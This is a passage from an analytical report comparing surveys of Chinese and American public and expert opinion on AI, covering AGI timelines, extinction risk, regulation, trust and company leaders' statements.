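Existential risk received the second-largest number of first choices, ahead of misinformation, wealth inequality, political tension and bias. When Corvino and Li combined all the rankings, it dropped to third as misinformation overtook it. One would expect this if a minority of students ranked extinction first while many others ranked it much lower. The welfare of AI systems came last by both measures.

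In a different question, the students ranked possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, worried them least, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. This is compatible with existential risk coming second among the dangers of AI, because a student could think that extinction is one of the worst things AI might cause and still consider nuclear war a likelier cause of it.

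Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day, but only 17.32 percent of the whole sample saw a threat to the human race. At most about a third of those who expected AI to surpass humans can therefore also have seen such a threat. Writers on AI safety usually treat the link between greater intelligence and danger as central to their argument, and it would have been useful to know whether the rest of these students had rejected that argument or never heard it.

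Tsinghua students, who reported more familiarity with AI, were less likely than those at Peking University to think that AI would surpass humans. In 2021, people in AI had also been slightly less likely to think so. The students were judging by the systems of early 2024, which were much weaker than today's, so the 50 percent figure is probably out of date.

Men were somewhat more optimistic than women, with 82.9 percent of men and 75.8 percent of women expecting more good than harm. Of all the students surveyed, 80 percent expected more good than harm and 85.3 percent wanted the government to regulate AI, so at least 65 percent must have held both views.

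Corvino and Li interpret the 60.7 percent who disagreed with the statement on cooperation as saying that AI will not be safe unless China and the United States work together. Most of them probably did mean that, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed. The figure therefore does not directly measure support for cooperation.

### The American figures

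Corvino and Li took many of their questions from American polls to compare the answers. They drew most closely on a poll of 2,444 US adults that the research group Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023 and weighted to match the population. They also cite polls by YouGov and Monmouth University, a joint poll by Harris and the research organization MITRE, and an international survey by Ipsos. The American figures come from 2022 and 2023 and are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

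| Topic | Chinese students, April 2024 | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 35% for, 43% against | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against; Rethink Priorities: 51% for, 25% against |
| More good than harm | 80% | Ipsos: 35% |
| Little or no worry about AI in own life | 49% | Rethink Priorities: 72% |
| Government regulation | 85% | Harris-MITRE: 82%; Rethink Priorities: 70%; Monmouth: 55% |
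| AI will become more intelligent than humans | 50% | Rethink Priorities: 67% |
| Threat to the human race | 17% | YouGov: 44% very or somewhat likely |
| AI's rank among causes of extinction | Last | Rethink Priorities: last |

The gaps are largest on benefits, a pause and the threat to humanity, and in each case the students were more relaxed about AI. Corvino and Li conclude that students in China are more optimistic than people in the United States and Europe. The table mostly supports this for the students they surveyed. It is less clear that nationality explains the gap, because they compared students at two elite universities with the general adult population of another country. American students at similar universities would have been a better match.

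Two rows complicate the overall pattern of Chinese students being less worried than American adults. The students were less likely to say that they worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their own lives. They were also less likely to think that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, which may partly explain why they worried less about extinction, since people who expect AI to remain less capable than humans have less reason to fear that it will destroy them.

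The size of the gap on regulation depends on which American poll is used. Harris and MITRE's figure is only three points below the students' 85 percent, while Monmouth's is 30 points below. But Monmouth asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Corvino and Li named no agency because China's regulatory system is different.

The threat figures also come from different questions. Corvino and Li asked about worry that AI threatens the human race, while the YouGov result they cite is about how likely AI is to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates than YouGov when it asked Americans about extinction within 10 or 50 years.

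Corvino and Li found no American survey question that matched theirs on cooperation. They cite two polls by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a US group. In one, 59 percent of American voters supported an agreement with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20 percent did not. In the other, 71 percent disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. These views are compatible, but neither shows whether Americans thought AI would be safe without cooperation.

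More recent American polls use stronger wording about advanced AI. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 percent of 1,509 US adults polled in summer 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about AI "dominating humans", and a quarter were not concerned at all. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a majority of 2,000 adults opposed developing human-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable, a position the institute campaigns for. Nobody seems to have asked a Chinese sample whether human-level AI should wait for such proof.

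### Uncontrolled AGI as a threat to China

The CISS poll is the best available evidence on how worried adults in China are about AGI, although it has only one question on the subject. In 2025, respondents rated each of 17 threats from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) or said they were not sure. The possibility of uncontrolled general and super AI becoming a reality averaged 2.86, a little below the midpoint of 3, and ranked 13th.

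| Challenge | Average score | High or very high | Low or very low | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 58% | 13% | 3% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 43% | 23% | 3% |
| False information and manipulation online | 3.21 | 41% | 25% | 2% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% | 28% | 4% |
| Uncontrolled general and super AI | 2.86 | 29% | 37% | 4% |
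| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 24% | 44% | 6% |
| Terrorist activities | 2.63 | 23% | 44% | 5% |

The percentages here are slightly lower than the published ones, which add up to about 102.6 percent in every row. The published percentages seem to have been calculated by dividing by 1,953, the number of people who rated US-China competition, although the answers in each row total 2,004. Dividing by 2,004 lowers the share who rated uncontrolled AI high or very high from 29.5 percent to 28.8 percent. The average scores stay the same because CISS excluded "not sure" answers from them. Even the corrected shares are approximate, since CISS reports only 2,000 valid responses.

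Opinions varied widely. About 8 percent of respondents rated the threat very high and 14 percent very low, and the most common answer was "medium". A medium rating may reflect a considered judgment, but it is also an easy choice for someone with no clear idea what general or super AI is. Few people answered "not sure", though only nuclear war and terrorism drew more of those answers.

Respondents rated uncontrolled AI as more threatening than nuclear war, whereas the students had ranked nuclear war well above AI as a cause of extinction. Much of the difference comes from the questions. CISS asked about threats to China, and people may have rated nuclear war low because they thought it unlikely, even if they also thought it would be terrible. Likewise, a respondent who believed that runaway superintelligence would kill everyone, but would never be built, might well have chosen "very low".

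Respondents worried more about foreign countries cutting China off from technology than about humans losing control of it. They also rated the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields as a greater danger than uncontrolled AI. In those fields, people could do enormous harm with AI that remained under their control. It is unsurprising that respondents to a survey about national security worried more about nearer, more familiar threats. When CISS asked about the main causes of insecurity in the world, fewer than 20 percent chose technological development, while 61 percent chose regional conflicts.

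### Earlier CISS surveys

The CISS surveys can't be used to track views on AGI over time because the AGI item is new. The first survey, in November 2022, listed nine threats, none of them about AI. The closest was the security of data flows. Respondents rated pandemics highest, which was natural when China still had strict COVID-19 controls.

The April 2024 survey of 2,662 adults included two items on AI. One covered military use of AI, and the other covered risks from civilian AI, which the Chinese version illustrates with false information, algorithmic discrimination and the movement of data across borders. CISS lists military AI among the issues that received considerable attention, after Taiwan and tensions with the United States. Neither item mentioned AGI or loss of control.

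In 2025 CISS replaced its survey item on military AI with one on nuclear, chemical and biological fields, removed the word "AI" from the item on false information, and changed the scale from four points to five. CISS reports that concern about AI in nuclear applications has risen noticeably. But respondents in 2024 rated military AI as a whole, so part of the change could come from the new wording.

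People in the CISS samples were also far better educated than China's population as a whole. CISS reports that in 2024 about three quarters of respondents had a bachelor's or vocational college degree as their highest qualification, and another 9 percent had a postgraduate degree. Only 3 percent had no more than a middle-school education. The quotas, which were the same in 2025, did not cover education. The 2025 survey's 29 percent is therefore a better guide to the views of educated adults who answer surveys online than to those of older people in the countryside.

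### Surveys that leave AGI out

No other Chinese opinion survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Nobody seems to have polled people in China on the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence either, although CLAI polled them on the pause letter within days of its publication.

CISS also ranked the ten main risks to China in 2026, drawing on the judgment of dozens of senior experts in international security. Tension over Taiwan came first and AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure came eighth, while uncontrolled AGI was not among the ten. The ranking covers a single year and takes probability into account, so an expert who expected AGI in the 2030s would have had good reason to leave it out, even if they thought it very dangerous.

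A much larger official survey, the 2024 national survey of scientific literacy, was an opportunity to ask the general public about these issues. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze its AI questions in *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析*. These questions were answered by 15,149 people aged 18 to 69, about a third of them in interviews at home and the rest online, and the researchers weighted the results to match the population by sex, region and age. Of the respondents, 48.4 percent were equally hopeful and worried about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 31.6 percent were more hopeful than worried.

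These responses were much less enthusiastic than those of the students surveyed the same year, 80 percent of whom expected more good than harm. Respondents to the official survey were asked about their feelings, though, and could choose an answer that combined hope with worry. More than four in ten also thought AI would replace their job or the one they wanted, but 83.2 percent were confident about China's development in AI.

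Tang and colleagues analyze ten questions about awareness and use of AI, work, everyday life and China's prospects in the field. None concerns AGI, extinction or loss of control. One question on these topics could have given a far better estimate of national opinion, because the survey reached farmers, factory workers and people with only primary schooling, whom online polls tend to miss.

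## Do Chinese AI experts expect AGI sooner or later than experts elsewhere?

In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, machine-learning researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those who took it in North America. The gap was 44 years in 2016. Zeng and Sun instead concluded that Chinese experts expect strong AI later than experts abroad, but their comparison was faulty. The international surveys are also flawed, because they sort people by where they studied, and many of the Asian respondents now work elsewhere.

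### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 responded. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a slightly higher bar than AGI, because the machines also have to be cheaper.

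Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a date. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves within each group, and found when the average probability reached 50 percent.

| Place of first degree | Respondents | Years to a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 68 | 30 | 2046 |
| North America | 64 | 74 | 2090 |
| China | 36 | 28 | 2044 |
| United States | 53 | 76 | 2092 |

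The forecast for all respondents together was 45 years. The North American forecast was 29 years later and the Asian forecast 15 years earlier, so the late North American forecast accounts for at least as much of the gap as the early Asian one.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained when Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, citations, seniority and question format. Europeans also gave later dates than Asians, though the difference was smaller.

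The two groups disagreed much less about some nearer-term developments. Both expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. Asians expected machines to be able to replace surgeons and retail salespeople about ten years earlier than North Americans did, and all occupations 64 years earlier. Only about a hundred people answered the question about all occupations, so the regional groups for that question were small.

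The figure for China comes from 36 people, a small sample for a claim about a country's experts. Grace and colleagues used undergraduate institution as a stand-in for country of origin, so they counted respondents as Chinese if they had been undergraduates in China. They note that many Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia by the time of the survey.

### Later rounds

The regional split appeared again in 2019, but less clearly. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analyzed forecasts from 296 authors at the same two conferences. They report that people with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave timelines 49 percent shorter than people with one from North America. They caution that none of their significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing many factors at once.

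The 49 percent figure also looks too high. Zhang and colleagues modeled the logarithm of the number of years and seem to have read the coefficients directly as percentages. The coefficient for Asia was −0.47 in one version of the model, which means timelines were about 37 percent shorter (1 − e^(−0.47)), and −0.50 in another, which means they were about 39 percent shorter.

The 2022 and 2023 rounds are better evidence. In both, as in 2016, Grace and colleagues found that researchers with Asian first degrees expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with North American ones. The 2023 regional groups were much larger, with 624 people from Asia and 414 from North America. Those from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents.

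The 44-year and 11-year gaps are not directly comparable, because the 44-year gap is with North Americans alone. The forecast dates were also much closer by 2023. Respondents as a whole put the 50 percent date at 2047, only 24 years away, so a gap of 11 years was still a large disagreement.

"Asia" is a broad category too. In 2016, 36 of the 68 Asian respondents had studied in China and 20 in India. The later results for Asia would be a poor guide to China if Chinese researchers held very different views from those in India and other Asian countries.

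More recent expert surveys include the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the panel's median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". That result combines all the experts, so it cannot show whether those in China differ from the rest. The regional figures date from 2023. AI has advanced so much since then that researchers everywhere have probably changed their forecasts, though not necessarily by the same amount.

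### Does the CLAI survey contradict this?

Zeng and Sun's claim that Chinese experts expect AGI later rests on a misreading of Walsh's figures. Without that misreading, the CLAI survey and the 2016 survey hardly contradict each other. The most common answer in the CLAI survey was 2050, and researchers with Chinese degrees in the 2016 survey gave a 50 percent date of 2044. Both are about four decades or more earlier than the date American-educated researchers gave. The median CLAI answer could still be much later than 2050, because "after 2120" was the second most common choice.

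If a difference remains, the timing of the surveys is unlikely to explain it. CLAI collected its answers in 2021, and the combined forecast of all respondents in the international surveys moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

Everyone in the international surveys had published at a top conference, while only 29 percent of CLAI's participants worked in AI. CLAI's AI specialists were, if anything, slightly more likely than its participants as a whole to say that strong AI would never arrive, which is some evidence against the idea that conference authors expect more from machine learning because they have seen it succeed. The choice of conferences does not seem to matter much either. In 2023, Grace and colleagues expanded their survey from two publication venues to six, and forecasts from the new venues differed from those of the original two by about three months.

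Emigration is harder to rule out as an explanation. CLAI spread its questionnaire on WeChat, so it probably reached mostly people living in China, whereas many of the Asian respondents in 2016 had left Asia. Working in America cannot by itself have made them expect AGI soon, since the American-educated respondents gave the latest dates of all. But the students who go abroad to work on AI may already have the highest hopes for it, in which case researchers who stayed in China would expect AGI later than the 2016 figures suggest. Comparing respondents by where they work now would help to test this.

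The questions also differed, and wording has a very large effect on these forecasts. In 2016, respondents from Asia forecast 30 years until machines could do every task but 104 years until they could do every job, although the two should arrive at about the same time. That 74-year difference is larger than the 44-year gap between forecasts from Asia and North America.

The question format also affects forecasts. Half of the respondents in 2023 gave a date for each of several probabilities, and the others gave a probability for each of several dates. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. CLAI asked for a date, which is closer to the first format, so its format does not explain later Chinese forecasts. Its definition of strong AI might, because it required AI to be autonomous and match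 humans in all aspects of intelligence.

With effects this large, we can't learn much about nationality by comparing two different surveys. The international surveys are much better evidence than CLAI's comparison with Walsh, because researchers from Asia and North America answered the same questions. They suggest that Chinese experts expected AGI sooner, at least among those who publish at international conferences.

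### What company leaders say about AGI

Public statements by well-known people show which views those in senior positions are willing to defend, but not what most experts think. The heads of AI companies also have products to sell and investors to attract, which may influence what they say.

The boldest statement came from Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, at the company's cloud conference in Hangzhou on September 24, 2025. Wu said achieving AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and AI would go on to surpass humans as artificial superintelligence, according to ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology. According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, which summarizes the speech, he said AGI should free people from 80 percent of routine work, while superintelligence would create "super scientists" and "super engineers". He described three stages on the way to superintelligence, starting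 with the emergence of intelligence.

Being certain that AGI will come is different from expecting it soon. Wu told the same audience that global investment in AI would exceed $4 trillion over the next five years. He also runs Alibaba's cloud business, which rents out computing power and so has good reason to promote such a future. Still, ChinaTalk describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, after years of more cautious and practical talk.

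Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, while Elon Musk was forecasting 2026, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). This is weak evidence that Chinese experts expect AGI later, because Musk's forecast was much earlier than most American researchers'. The 2023 survey's 50 percent date was 2047, so Li's "at least 2034" could still be a fairly early forecast.

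Among the younger companies, DeepSeek has the strongest reputation for pursuing AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that Western observers tend to treat it as the only Chinese lab with that focus.

The Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) is another example besides DeepSeek. ChinaTalk quotes its head, Zhang Peng, on a route to AGI that begins with building a "brain" able to handle language and images and to make judgments about the physical world. Developers then give it "hands and feet" so that it can act. The results of its actions serve as a training signal, and the cycle repeats.

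Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted a summit called AGI-Next in Beijing on January 10, 2026. The speakers included Zhipu's founder Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Speakers said chatbots were reaching their limits and the industry should turn to agents that can carry out complex tasks, according to Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026). They also warned about the technological gap between Chinese models and the best American ones.

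Yao worked at OpenAI before he became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Awesome Capital reports that he wants to build AGI, and treats this as a sign that Chinese companies are moving toward the American approach. Until recently, many of them focused on uses for AI in factories and consumer electronics while they tried to catch up and dealt with American chip controls. If these limits were the main reason for their silence about AGI, that silence is weak evidence of when they expected it.

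### Other routes and warnings

Some Chinese scientists want AGI but doubt that larger language models will lead to it. Song-Chun Zhu of Peking University, one of the best known, sets a standard for general AI that a better chatbot would not necessarily meet.

Researchers in the central Chinese city of Wuhan are working on an alternative to language models. According to CSET, projects there expose AI to real-world challenges, which it considers part of a Chinese "march to general AI". Zhang's plan for a model that learns from its own actions partly resembles this approach, but it starts from a large model. People who are skeptical of language models can therefore expect AGI early or late, depending on how quickly they think the alternative will work.

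Scientists who warn about the dangers of advanced AI, such as Andrew Yao and Huang Tiejun, do not necessarily expect AGI soon. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could share their concern if they also think making it safe would take just as long.

In the 2023 international survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent among researchers who had studied in Asia and 5 percent among those who had studied in Europe or North America. On another question, however, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5 percent in both groups. The group that had studied in Asia also gave higher probabilities to good outcomes.

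| Long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | Asia (median) | North America (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Researchers from Asia were therefore more hopeful overall, but no less likely to take extinction seriously, much like the honored experts of 2021.

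### Is China pursuing AGI?

American politicians and AI companies often speak of a race with China to build AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), who writes about Chinese technology and industrial policy, questions in *Does China care about AGI?* whether China's leaders see it that way. He observes that officials in Beijing and Washington have similar ideas of what is at stake in fields such as quantum technology, fusion and space. Both governments think AI is extremely important. But the belief that AGI may be close is a powerful force in the United States, while Beijing seems not to care about a race to reach it.

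In another article in his newsletter, High Capacity, he extends the argument to companies. Chinese developers are building advanced models too, he writes, but they talk less about AGI as a turning point in human history. They compete instead on efficiency, getting people to use AI and building it into physical products. He attributes this to the industry's constraints and the government's priorities.

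His own writing also contains evidence against the broader version of this argument. In the same article he names as exceptions Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who run some of the most important AI developers in the country. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan says that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, and contrasts them with policymakers. The case for indifference to AGI is therefore much stronger for the government than for the laboratories, where the statements from Zhipu and Tencent weaken it further.

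In October 2025, Helen Toner, then interim executive director of CSET, rejected the idea that China was focusing solely on applications while the United States pursued AGI. She said in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* that some Chinese researchers and some parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, but that the interest was mainly among smaller startups such as DeepSeek. Her account is compatible with Chan's if a minority of officials care about AGI and the top leadership has other priorities.

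ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a debate between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a skeptic. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as racing. Skeptics argue that China has no crash program for AGI, that its leading laboratories have much less money than their American rivals, and that officials who praise AI usually mean things like industrial automation. Believers can point to the attention and investment that followed DeepSeek's success, and to the mention of 通用人工智能 in the 2026 five-year plan, though the term is ambiguous, which makes the plan weaker evidence.

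The size of the effort is also poor evidence about forecasts. A government that expected AGI within ten years might still spend its money on adoption because it lacked the chips to compete at the frontier or thought it could copy the leaders cheaply. A government might also fund AGI research generously while expecting AGI only in 2060, because it valued the discoveries researchers would make along the way.

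## How do Chinese views of AI in general compare with those in other countries?

In international polls that include mainland China, people there are usually among the most positive about AI, while Americans are usually among the least positive. People in India, Indonesia, Nigeria and several other emerging economies report attitudes similar to those in China, so China is less exceptional than the contrast with the United States suggests.

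The main questions in these polls concern AI that people already use or could soon buy, so the results say little about AGI.

### Benefits and drawbacks of AI products

The market research company Ipsos asks adults online whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In the 2022 edition of its survey, conducted in late 2021, 78 percent agreed in China and 35 percent in the United States, compared with an average of 52 percent across all countries surveyed. In spring 2024 the figures were 83 percent in China, 39 percent in the United States and 55 percent overall. Agreement had risen in both countries, and the gap between them had grown by only one point, to 44.

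Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium of data on AI, shows that agreement in China rose nine points between 2022 and 2025. That would put the Chinese figure at 87 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 59 percent. Agreement rose even more in Germany (12 points) and France (10 points), though from much lower levels. China's lead over the average was 26 points in 2022 and 28 points in both 2024 and 2025, so Chinese opinion has moved roughly in step with opinion elsewhere. The comparison is approximate because Ipsos has changed which countries it surveys.

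The Chinese figure for 2025 is hard to check. Stanford HAI explains in a footnote that Ipsos supplied the 2025 data for China, but that these "may not appear in their published reports". Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, 2025. The AI Index chart on excitement and nervousness covers 31 countries, including China, while the chart on trust in governments to regulate AI covers 30 and omits China. China therefore seems to have been an extra country outside the published set. Among the 30 countries in the trust chart, the United States had the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI (31 percent) and Singapore the highest (81 percent).

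### Excitement, nervousness and the economy

Ipsos also asks, in separate questions, whether products and services using AI make people excited and whether they make people nervous, so a person can agree with both. In 2025 the averages were 53 percent excited and 52 percent nervous. According to Stanford HAI, excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, and fewer than half of respondents in each were nervous. Respondents in North American and European countries were generally less excited and more nervous.

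In China, 78 percent of respondents expected AI to help them get things done faster, compared with an average of 56 percent.

Ipsos (2026) reports that 83 percent of respondents in China were excited about AI. The figures vary considerably among countries in Asia and the Pacific.

| Country | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 63% |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% |
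| Singapore | 61% | 58% |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% |
| Australia | 36% | 67% |

People in India and Thailand are nearly as excited about AI as people in China, but Ipsos describes them as much more nervous. China therefore stands out within Asia mostly because so few people there are both excited and uneasy.

China differs more clearly from its neighbors in how people expect AI to affect the economy. In 2026, 77 percent of respondents in China expected greater use of AI to improve the economy, compared with 65 percent in India. In Australia and New Zealand, more people expected harm than improvement. In South Korea, 74 percent were excited about AI, but only 14 percent thought it would improve the job market, while 55 percent thought AI would make the job market worse.

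Chinese respondents also have reservations about the AI tools they use. Ipsos found that 79 percent do not always trust these tools but use them anyway, the highest share in the region. The lowest was 52 percent, in Australia. Ipsos takes this as evidence that use is outpacing trust. But the 79 percent could include people who trust a chatbot nine times out of ten. The figure is also bound to be high where many people use AI, because those who never use it cannot truthfully agree with the statement.

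Another finding from the same edition suggests that this caution often has little effect on behavior. Ipsos' press release *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (2026) reports that half of users in China do not check AI's work. It also reports that people now trust AI more than they trust humans, especially in China, though someone could trust AI more without trusting either very much.

### Who answers Ipsos in China

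Ipsos describes its samples in mainland China and some other countries as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population. It advises readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" part of society. Its American sample is meant to represent adults under 75 in general, so the survey compares more connected Chinese people with a broader group of Americans.

This probably makes the gap look larger than it is. In most countries, people with degrees and higher incomes are more favorable to AI, so a sample with too many of them will be too favorable. But this bias could hardly account for the whole 44-point gap. Even in the extreme case where connected people made up only two thirds of Chinese adults and just 40 percent of the rest agreed with the statement, national agreement in 2024 would have been about 69 percent, still 30 points above the American figure.

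### Trust and use at work in 47 countries

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest of these surveys, with 48,340 people in 47 countries, or about 1,030 per country. Their report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), treats trust in AI as a willingness to do things such as rely on its output or share the information it needs to work. This measure is closer to behavior than Ipsos's questions about excitement.

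In the Melbourne survey, 69 percent of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure is well below the 83 percent that Ipsos found in 2024, while the American figure is only four points below the Ipsos result. The Melbourne survey also let respondents say that benefits and risks are balanced, and some people in China who agree with the Ipsos statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may choose that answer when it is available.

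| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Benefits outweigh risks | About 50% | 38% |
| Use AI regularly and intentionally | 80% | 58% |
| Believe they can use AI effectively | About 75% | About 50% |

China shows the same pattern as other emerging economies, but more strongly. Gillespie and colleagues list China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the six emerging economies where use, trust and acceptance are most consistently high. These countries have little in common politically or culturally, which is a reason to be wary of explanations that apply only to China. Some rich countries, such as Norway, Singapore and Switzerland, also have comparatively positive views.

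People in all 47 countries, including China, had more confidence in the technical ability of AI systems than in their safety, security and effects on society, so high trust in China is partly confidence that the systems work.

Stanford HAI notes from the same data that more than 80 percent of employees surveyed in China used AI at work on a regular or semi-regular basis, compared with an average of 58 percent. India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also exceeded 80 percent.

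The survey may overstate how much higher use is in poorer countries. It was conducted online, and Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. Its chapter on the economy uses data on whole populations and reports the opposite pattern, with higher adoption in countries with higher income per person. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between the two groups of countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but they did not control for everything else that sets online respondents apart.

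### Why Edelman has two figures for trust in China

Edelman, a public relations firm that also sells advice on AI, has published two very different figures for trust in AI in China within a single year. *The AI Trust Imperative*, by Justin Westcott, who chairs the firm's technology business, gives 72 percent for China and 32 percent for the United States. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports 87 percent for China.

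Both times, Edelman asked people to rate their trust in artificial intelligence on a nine-point scale, and counted anyone who chose one of the top four points as trusting it.

The two figures come from different Edelman surveys. The 72 percent comes from Edelman's large yearly survey of 28 countries, published in February 2025 as *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance*. That survey covers trust in many institutions and industries, and Edelman asked only half the sample the AI question. The 87 percent comes from a poll of 1,000 people in each of five countries, conducted between October 17 and 27, 2025. Edelman calls this poll its first study dedicated to trust and AI.

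In the second poll, Edelman reports changes since November 2023 and skips the survey in between. Subtracting these changes gives the earliest figures below.

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 78% | 30% |
| Yearly survey published February 2025 | 72% | 32% |
| October 2025 | 87% | 32% |

The nine-point rise that Edelman presents for China was therefore a six-point fall followed by a 15-point rise. Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point rise. Even if the half sample in the yearly survey had only 500 people, random samples of these sizes would rarely differ by more than about five points.

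Opinion may have shifted during 2025, but the change of survey probably contributed to the higher Chinese figure, so the two figures are not reliable evidence of a trend. People can answer differently in a poll entirely about AI than in one about trust in general, depending on which questions come first. Working back from the changes Edelman published, trust also seems to have risen by about 15 points in Brazil between the same two surveys, and by at least seven in Germany and Britain. Whatever raised the Chinese figure was therefore not unique to China, though it had no visible effect in the United States.

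The choice of figure matters more for China's rank than for the comparison with America, where the gap is large either way (40 points with one figure and 55 with the other). In the yearly survey, three of the 28 countries reported more trust in AI than China did, but the October poll left out most of the countries that might have ranked above China again.

### Trusting AI and embracing it

The October poll also had questions on enthusiasm and on the effects of AI on society. Several were about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

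| Answer in October 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| Embrace its growing use | 54% | 17% |
| Reject its growing use | 10% | 49% |
| Generative AI will improve most people's work lives | 71% | 40% |
| It will lift people out of poverty | 73% | 33% |
| People like me will be left behind | 26% | 54% |
| Use AI at work at least weekly (employees) | 60% | 37% |

Edelman's respondents described their attitude to AI as resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic or passionate. Edelman then labelled the last two answers "embrace" and the first two "reject", so even people who were only hesitant count as rejecting AI. About 36 percent of Chinese respondents must have chosen "comfortable", which falls in neither group. Many people in China evidently trust AI without being enthusiastic about it.

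Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) gave the poll's figures for people who embrace AI, 54 percent in China and 17 percent in the US, but not its figures for trust. Readers could easily mistake the 54 percent for the share of people in China who trust AI.

For the statements about poverty, work and being left behind, people had to choose the more likely of two opposite outcomes, so those who expected little change had no suitable answer. The results show which way people lean, but they make opinions look more settled than they are.

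Trust in AI barely varied with age in China, where it was 88 percent among people under 35 and 86 percent among those 55 and over. In the United States, it fell from 40 percent in the younger group to 23 percent in the older one. Chinese views differed more by income, with 36 percent of the poorest quarter of respondents expecting to be left behind, compared with 21 percent of the richest quarter.

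In China, Edelman left out its questions about political leaning and about whether people trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about generative AI. Its data therefore cannot show whether people there who trust AI also tend to trust the officials who oversee it.

Chinese respondents report high trust in most things Edelman asks about. In a later survey, Edelman (2026) put average trust in business, government, media and nongovernmental organizations at 80 percent in China, 47 percent in the United States and 57 percent across 28 countries. China was also one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose that year while it fell globally, according to *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026). Part of the gap between China and the United States in trust in AI may therefore reflect general trust rather than views of AI. But the AI gap is larger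 than the 33-point gap in general trust, because Americans trust AI less than they trust their institutions.

### What Pew can and cannot show

Pew Research Center's surveys leave out mainland China, so they can't show what people there think, only how others view China. Across the 25 countries in its 2025 survey, a median of 27 percent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 53 percent for the European Union.

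Pew's main question allows a rough comparison with Chinese data. Pew asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2024 Chinese survey of scientific literacy included a similar question about hope and worry.

| | China, 2024 | Median of 25 countries (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly positive | 31.6% | 16% |
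| Equally positive and negative | 48.4% | 42% |
| Mainly negative | At most 20% | 34% |

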